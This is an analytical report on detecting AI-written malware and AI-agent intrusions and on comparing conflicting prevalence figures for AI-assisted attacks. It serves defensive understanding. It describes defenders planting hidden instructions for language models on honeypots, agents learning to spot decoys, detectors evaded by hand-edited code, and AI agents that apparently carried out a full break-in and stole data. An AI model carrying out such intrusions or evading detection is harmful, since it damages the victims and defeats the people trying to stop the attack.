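AI-written code is especially hard to detect when it is mixed with code written by people. In *HybridCodeAuthorship*, Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026) took 4,814 Python files that people had written before modern coding assistants existed and asked three models to replace between 10% and 100% of the code. They then tested whether detectors could find the replacements. The better of two detectors scored 0.56 when judging single lines and 0.48 when judging blocks of lines.

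Orel and colleagues also tested mixed code, most of it human work that a model had completed or rewritten. Their best detector labelled 39% of it correctly, 58% as entirely AI-written and about 2% as purely human. It usually detected that AI had been involved but tended to overestimate how much, so an estimate of AI's share of an attack based on such a tool would probably be too high.

Neither test covers an attacker who edits an AI's code by hand, as in the invented example. According to *Droid* (2025), detectors can work well on code from honest people but are vulnerable to code deliberately altered to escape them. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) reviews work on AI-written text and reports that, in theory, the more AI and human writing overlap, the less accurate any detector can be. It adds that people have spotted some AI-written texts only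 because they contained accidental leftovers from the tool, much as an open directory gave VoidLink away.

### Traces in behaviour

Defenders can notice that a program is stealing files without knowing who wrote it. In *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026), researchers ran AI-written malware in a sandbox, an isolated environment for watching what a program does. The code often looked quite different from the real malware it was supposed to match, but it still did the intended harm. Older security products that look only for known pieces of code could therefore miss it, while products that watch behaviour could catch it as easily as a human-written version.

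An AI agent working inside a network can leave further traces, because it chooses its steps during the attack. Speed is the most obvious, but, as with GTG-1002, it doesn't rule out an ordinary script. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that a conventional script may follow a fixed sequence whatever it finds, while an agent can interpret the results and change its plan. A person can also adapt, but not at that pace, so activity that is both very fast and adaptive is better evidence of an agent than speed alone.

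Defenders can also set traps called honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract attackers and record what they do. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), researchers have been placing hidden instructions for language models on these decoys since late 2024. An agent that obeys the instructions reveals that it is an AI, and some decoys can also disrupt its attack.

This method is becoming less reliable because developers increasingly train models to resist hidden instructions. Agents can also learn to recognise decoys. In one experiment, an agent given clues about honeypots correctly identified common ones in 97% of cases, compared with 19% without the clues. A honeypot also works only if the attacker comes across it.

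Traps for language models are also useless against attacks in which AI only wrote the malware. In Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Malware Exhibits Multi-Cloud Capabilities and AI Code*, a specialist named Varadarajan suggests filling networks with fake vulnerabilities to make a model follow false leads. That could work against an AI agent, but VoidLink's operators apparently used no AI during their break-ins, so there would have been no model to mislead.

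An agent's mistakes may help defenders more. The agent that Aurora's operator used often failed at first and tried again, and repeated failures, such as rejected logins, are a common cause of security alarms. The alarms would be just as useful if a person had made the mistakes.

Traces help only if somebody responds in time, and the intruders in Microsoft's case needed just 13 minutes. Activity that fast may stand out, and a bank's monitoring centre might cut off the affected machines, but the furniture maker's staff would probably not discover the same traces until the next morning.

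## How common are attacks that use AI?

In March 2026 Bi.Zone called AI-assisted attacks rare, putting them below 1% of attacks on Russian companies in 2025. By June it was reporting that AI-assisted targeted attacks had risen by 93% in 2025 and then threefold in early 2026. Both claims can be true, because a very small number can grow quickly and still be small.

### Fast growth from a small base

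If Russian companies had suffered 10,000 attacks in 2025 and 90 of them had involved AI, the share would have been 0.9%. A rise of 93% would mean there were about 47 such attacks the year before. If the 90 then tripled to 270, the share would be 2.7% if the total stayed the same, or about 2.2% if the total grew by a quarter. Bi.Zone gave 1% only as an upper limit, so the real share could be much lower, and a share of 0.1% would triple to 0.3%. Even from 1%, the share would have to triple almost four times before most attacks involved AI (1, 3, 9, 27, 81).

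This calculation combines the 1% figure, which covers all attacks on Russian companies, with growth rates for only targeted attacks, in which the attackers pick a particular victim. AI may be more common in targeted attacks.

"Threefold" is also ambiguous. In the Russian version, which CNews published on 5 June, the number of cases had grown "another three times" since the start of 2026. If Bi.Zone compared the first months of 2026 with the same months of 2025, the share could have reached nearly 3%. But if there were already three times as many cases in five months as in all of 2025, the annual rate would be 7.2 times that of 2025, and the upper limit would be about 7%.

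Bi.Zone didn't publish the number of cases, so the 93% rise could be from 14 to 27 or from 1,400 to 2,700. If the numbers were small, one busy group could account for most of the growth, as could analysts getting better at recognising AI-written code. Some real growth is likely, since other security companies report it too. The 1% includes only attacks in which analysts recognised AI, so the true share was probably higher.

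### What were the 31 million alerts?

In October 2026 the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti published much more dramatic numbers in *ИИ стал чаще атаковать сайты российских компаний* ("AI is attacking Russian companies' websites more often"). The state broadcaster's news site Vesti summarised the article in *Число кибератак с использованием ИИ выросло в пять раз за три месяца* ("The number of cyberattacks using AI grew fivefold in three months"), crediting the research to Positive Technologies, Bi.Zone and the cloud provider Cloud.ru. Vesti reported that AI attacks rose from 1.1% to 5.6% of all network threats in one quarter, reaching 1.7 million, and that security systems reacted 31 million times to suspicious requests connected with AI.

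Positive Technologies explains the same percentages differently on its blog for investors. It reports that security events with signs of AI rose from 19 million in the second quarter to 31 million in the third, and that attempts to exploit vulnerabilities rose from 1.1% to 5.6% of those events. The percentages are therefore shares of AI-related events, not of all threats.

The arithmetic supports this version, since 5.6% of 31 million is 1.7 million, the number Vesti gives for AI attacks. If 1.7 million were 5.6% of all network threats, there would have been only about 30 million threats in total, no more than the AI-related alerts alone.

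The "fivefold" in the headline is also wrong. The share of exploitation attempts grew fivefold, but their number grew about eightfold, from roughly 0.2 million to 1.7 million, while all AI-related events grew by 65%. Positive Technologies made a similar mistake in its own headline, writing that AI agents were looking for ways into Russian websites five times as often.

AI's share of all the events is unknown. SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, reports that the total rose by 12% but doesn't give the total. If AI-related events grew by 65% and all events by 12%, AI's share grew by nearly half (1.65 / 1.12 = 1.47). It could have gone from 2% to 3%, or from 40% to 59%.

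Every number in Vesti's summary matches Positive Technologies' data or follows from it. The data came from websites behind PT AF Cloud, a Positive Technologies product that filters requests to web applications. So although Vesti names Bi.Zone as a contributor, these figures don't update Bi.Zone's estimate of below 1%.

### How did Positive Technologies recognise AI?

The company's analysts counted requests with "explicit AI markers". Neither the blog nor SecurityLab lists the markers, but an obvious candidate is the User-Agent, a label that a program sends to identify itself to a website. AI companies' crawlers, which collect web pages, often identify themselves this way. Pavel Parkhomets, who manages the product, described a shift from relatively harmless crawlers to tools that behave more like vulnerability scanners. About 29 million of the 31 million events weren't attempts to exploit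 anything, and some of those may have come from crawlers that set off a filter.

Labels are also easy to fake. The Russian security company Solar found attackers disguising malicious requests as visits from ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and other AI services, as Vesti reports in *РБК: злоумышленники атакуют российские сайты под видом ИИ-ботов* ("Attackers target Russian sites disguised as AI bots", 2026). Solar thinks they do this because businesses see AI agents as a source of customers and tend to trust them. An attacker can fake these visits with an ordinary script, without using AI.

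Solar first saw fake labels in August 2026. That month, Positive Technologies recorded 3.8 times as many AI-related events as in July. The company suspects the increase came from new models released in May and June, which attackers needed time to build into their tools. Fake labels may have added to the increase, but nobody has published how many there were. The count can also be too low, because an agent that labels itself as an ordinary browser may have nothing that marks it as AI.

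The quarterly rise depends heavily on that jump. September still had almost three times as many events as July, so the 31 million must divide into roughly 4 million in July, 15 million in August and 12 million in September. July was therefore below the second quarter's monthly average of just over 6 million.

Most of the attacks used familiar methods. About 59% of the detections were SQL injection, which targets the database behind a website and which ordinary scanners have attempted for years. Positive Technologies concluded that AI lets attackers try known methods on more sites at lower cost. That conclusion seems reasonable, and it doesn't depend on the exact number of events.

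### Alerts, attacks and break-ins

Other Russian counts for 2026 are thousands of times smaller because they use a different unit. Коммерсантъ's *Число кибератак участников финрынка выросло на 20% в третьем квартале* (2026) reports that the IT company Informzashchita estimated 4,200 attacks on the financial sector in the third quarter, whether or not they used AI. It also reports that Solar counted 31,700 confirmed incidents over nine months, up 38%. Critical incidents rose 2.4-fold, so even one company's growth rate depends on which incidents it counts.

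AI's apparent share can change completely depending on what is counted. Suppose one gang's AI agent sends 5,000 malicious requests to the furniture maker's website and fails to break in. Another gang, which doesn't use AI, breaks in by emailing the accountant. AI then accounts for 100% of the blocked web requests, 50% of the attacks and 0% of the successful break-ins.

News reports often don't make clear what a figure counts. By 3 December, CNews had presented the 65% rise as growth in bot traffic generated by neural networks, under a headline about hackers' tame neural networks wrecking Russian companies' websites. Positive Technologies had counted requests with AI markers on the sites it protects, and most of them weren't attempts to break in.

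### Two estimates of 16%

Spikatel, a Russian company with a threat monitoring centre, reported that attacks on the country's financial sector rose by 28% in January to April 2026 from a year earlier. Attackers used AI tools in about 16% of cases, according to www1.ru's *AI Goes Dark Side*. That is at least five times the share that Bi.Zone's figures suggest for early 2026, which is below 3% if "threefold" means a rise from below 1%.

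The two companies may be counting different things. Bi.Zone's published example was a set of scripts written by AI. The article about Spikatel also covers phishing messages, fake voices and other fraud against banks, where AI is easy to use. If Spikatel counts a fake phone call as an attack and Bi.Zone doesn't, both could be right. But this is hard to check, because Spikatel's 16% comes without the number of cases behind it or an explanation of how its analysts recognised AI.

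Other comments in the same article don't establish how common AI-assisted attacks are. F6, which counted nine state-aligned groups using AI, said it had seen only isolated AI-automated attacks in 2025 but now saw attempts every day. Informzashchita's figure of 4,200 attacks in a quarter is about 46 a day. One AI-assisted attempt a day would be about 2% of that, and seven would be about 15%, so "every day" is consistent with a low estimate as well as with Spikatel's. Sergey Zorin, deputy chairman of the board at Tsifra Bank, thought such incidents weren't yet widespread but had become more elegant and harder to detect.

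The other 16% is a worldwide figure from InfoWatch, a Russian data protection software company. In September 2026 CNews reported InfoWatch's finding that attackers used AI tools in about one in six incidents and successful network breaches, and in 86% of phishing attacks. InfoWatch based its report on a study of global trends rather than a count of its own customers' incidents, so the 16% probably comes from someone else's research, which CNews doesn't name.

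The 16% and the 86% are hard to reconcile. If both described the same set of incidents, phishing could make up at most about 19% of them (0.16 / 0.86), and that much only if no other kind of attack involved AI. That seems low for one of the most common ways into a company. The 86% may instead be a share of phishing emails, most of which never lead to an incident.

The matching 16% figures do not confirm each other. One covers Russian finance over four months, the other covers the world over an unstated period, and neither was published with its underlying cases.

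The Russian trade publication ComNews also covered InfoWatch's report, in *ИИ атакует. Каждый шестой взлом не подвластен человеку* ("AI attacks. Every sixth break-in is beyond human control", 2026). The headline greatly overstates the finding, since a person who uses an AI tool in a break-in can still fully control the attack. ComNews adds that malicious AI-bot traffic rose by 187% in a year, but a few very active bots could account for much of that increase.

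### Two figures of 89%

The American security company CrowdStrike reported an 89% rise in 2025 in attacks where the attackers used AI, according to ASIS International's *Attackers Increasingly Use AI To Target Trust, CrowdStrike Finds*. This is close to Bi.Zone's 93% for the same year. The two companies see different victims, so their similar figures make it more likely that the growth was real. But a growth rate doesn't measure how common the attacks were, because 89% growth could take the share from 0.5% to about 1% or from 20% to nearly 40%.

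It is also unclear whether CrowdStrike counted only attacks in which it saw AI being used or all attacks by groups known to use AI. If a group once used a chatbot to write its emails and later carried out 50 attacks without AI, CrowdStrike might count none of the 50 under the first method but would count all of them under the second.

CrowdStrike also estimated that 82% of the attacks it detected in 2025 involved no malware. Those attacks contain no malicious program to check for signs of AI, so a company that recognises AI mainly from code would miss its use in most of them.

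The figure 89% also appears in a 2026 study by the security company TrendAI, but there it is the share of financial institutions that had noticed a rise in AI-driven attacks over the past year (TechCentral.ie, *TrendAI report reveals threat landscape for financial sector*, 2026). If 100 banks each faced 10,000 attacks a year, and the number involving AI at each bank rose from one to two, all 100 could truthfully report a rise even though only 0.02% of the attacks involved AI.

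| Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bi.Zone | Below 1% in 2025 | Attacks on Russian companies |
| Positive Technologies | 31 million in July to September 2026 | Alerts about web requests with AI markers |
| Spikatel | About 16% in January to April 2026 | Attacks on Russian finance |
| InfoWatch | About 16% | Incidents and successful breaches worldwide |
| CrowdStrike | Up 89% in 2025 | Attacks where the attackers used AI |
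| TrendAI | 89% in 2026 | Financial institutions that noticed a rise |

### The Sberbank forecast

In May 2025 Stanislav Kuznetsov of Sberbank forecast that 85% of the world's cyberattacks in 2026 would involve AI. In the remarks that TASS published, he didn't define an attack or explain how much AI use it would need to count. He mentioned new viruses, phishing websites, deepfakes and the search for vulnerabilities, so his definition seems broad.

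No available measure can properly test Kuznetsov's forecast. The figures from Bi.Zone, Spikatel and Positive Technologies each cover only part of Russia, and those from CrowdStrike and TrendAI aren't shares of attacks. InfoWatch's 16% is the most comparable figure because it is a worldwide share, although its origin is unclear. InfoWatch's 86% for phishing is almost exactly what Kuznetsov predicted, but it covers only one kind of attack.

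If InfoWatch's 16% is roughly right for the cases that analysts recognise, the 85% forecast could be correct only if AI played an unnoticed part in another 69% of attacks. Analysts would then be missing about four out of five AI-assisted attacks. This is possible, since an attacker who has a chatbot translate an email may leave no sign of it. But 85% looks far too high as a forecast of attacks in which anyone could show that AI was involved.

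### How often does AI do most of the work?

Like the Sberbank forecast, these figures don't measure how much of the work AI did. If analysts find that attackers used AI in 160 of 1,000 attacks, the AI-assisted share is 16%, whether AI did most of the work in all 160, in ten or in none.

Growth rates have the same weakness. If AI-assisted attacks triple because more gangs use chatbots to write emails, the number carried out mostly by AI may not change.

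By Bi.Zone's count, the attacks Skulkin described would make up less than 1% of attacks on Russian companies in 2025, because they can't outnumber all the attacks that used AI. The share could be higher if Bi.Zone missed some uses of AI.

Investigators could measure how often AI does most of an attack by estimating its share in each case and publishing how many cases they examined. The closest evidence so far covers a single attack. *Positive Technologies расследовала кибератаку с участием ИИ-агентов* (Илюхин, 2026) describes a break-in at a Russian company that AI agents seem to have carried out from start to finish. In about three hours, the intruders got in through an externally accessible service, reached more than ten machines and stole information from critical systems. The agents tried several routes through the network at once and quickly corrected their mistakes.

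Denis Goydenko, who heads incident response at Positive Technologies, described the attack as "presumably" run entirely by AI agents. A person could have approved some steps unseen, as in the CyberStrikeAI attacks. Goydenko called it the first successful attack of this kind that the team had investigated. The report came out in November 2026, a month after the same company announced 31 million AI-related alerts.
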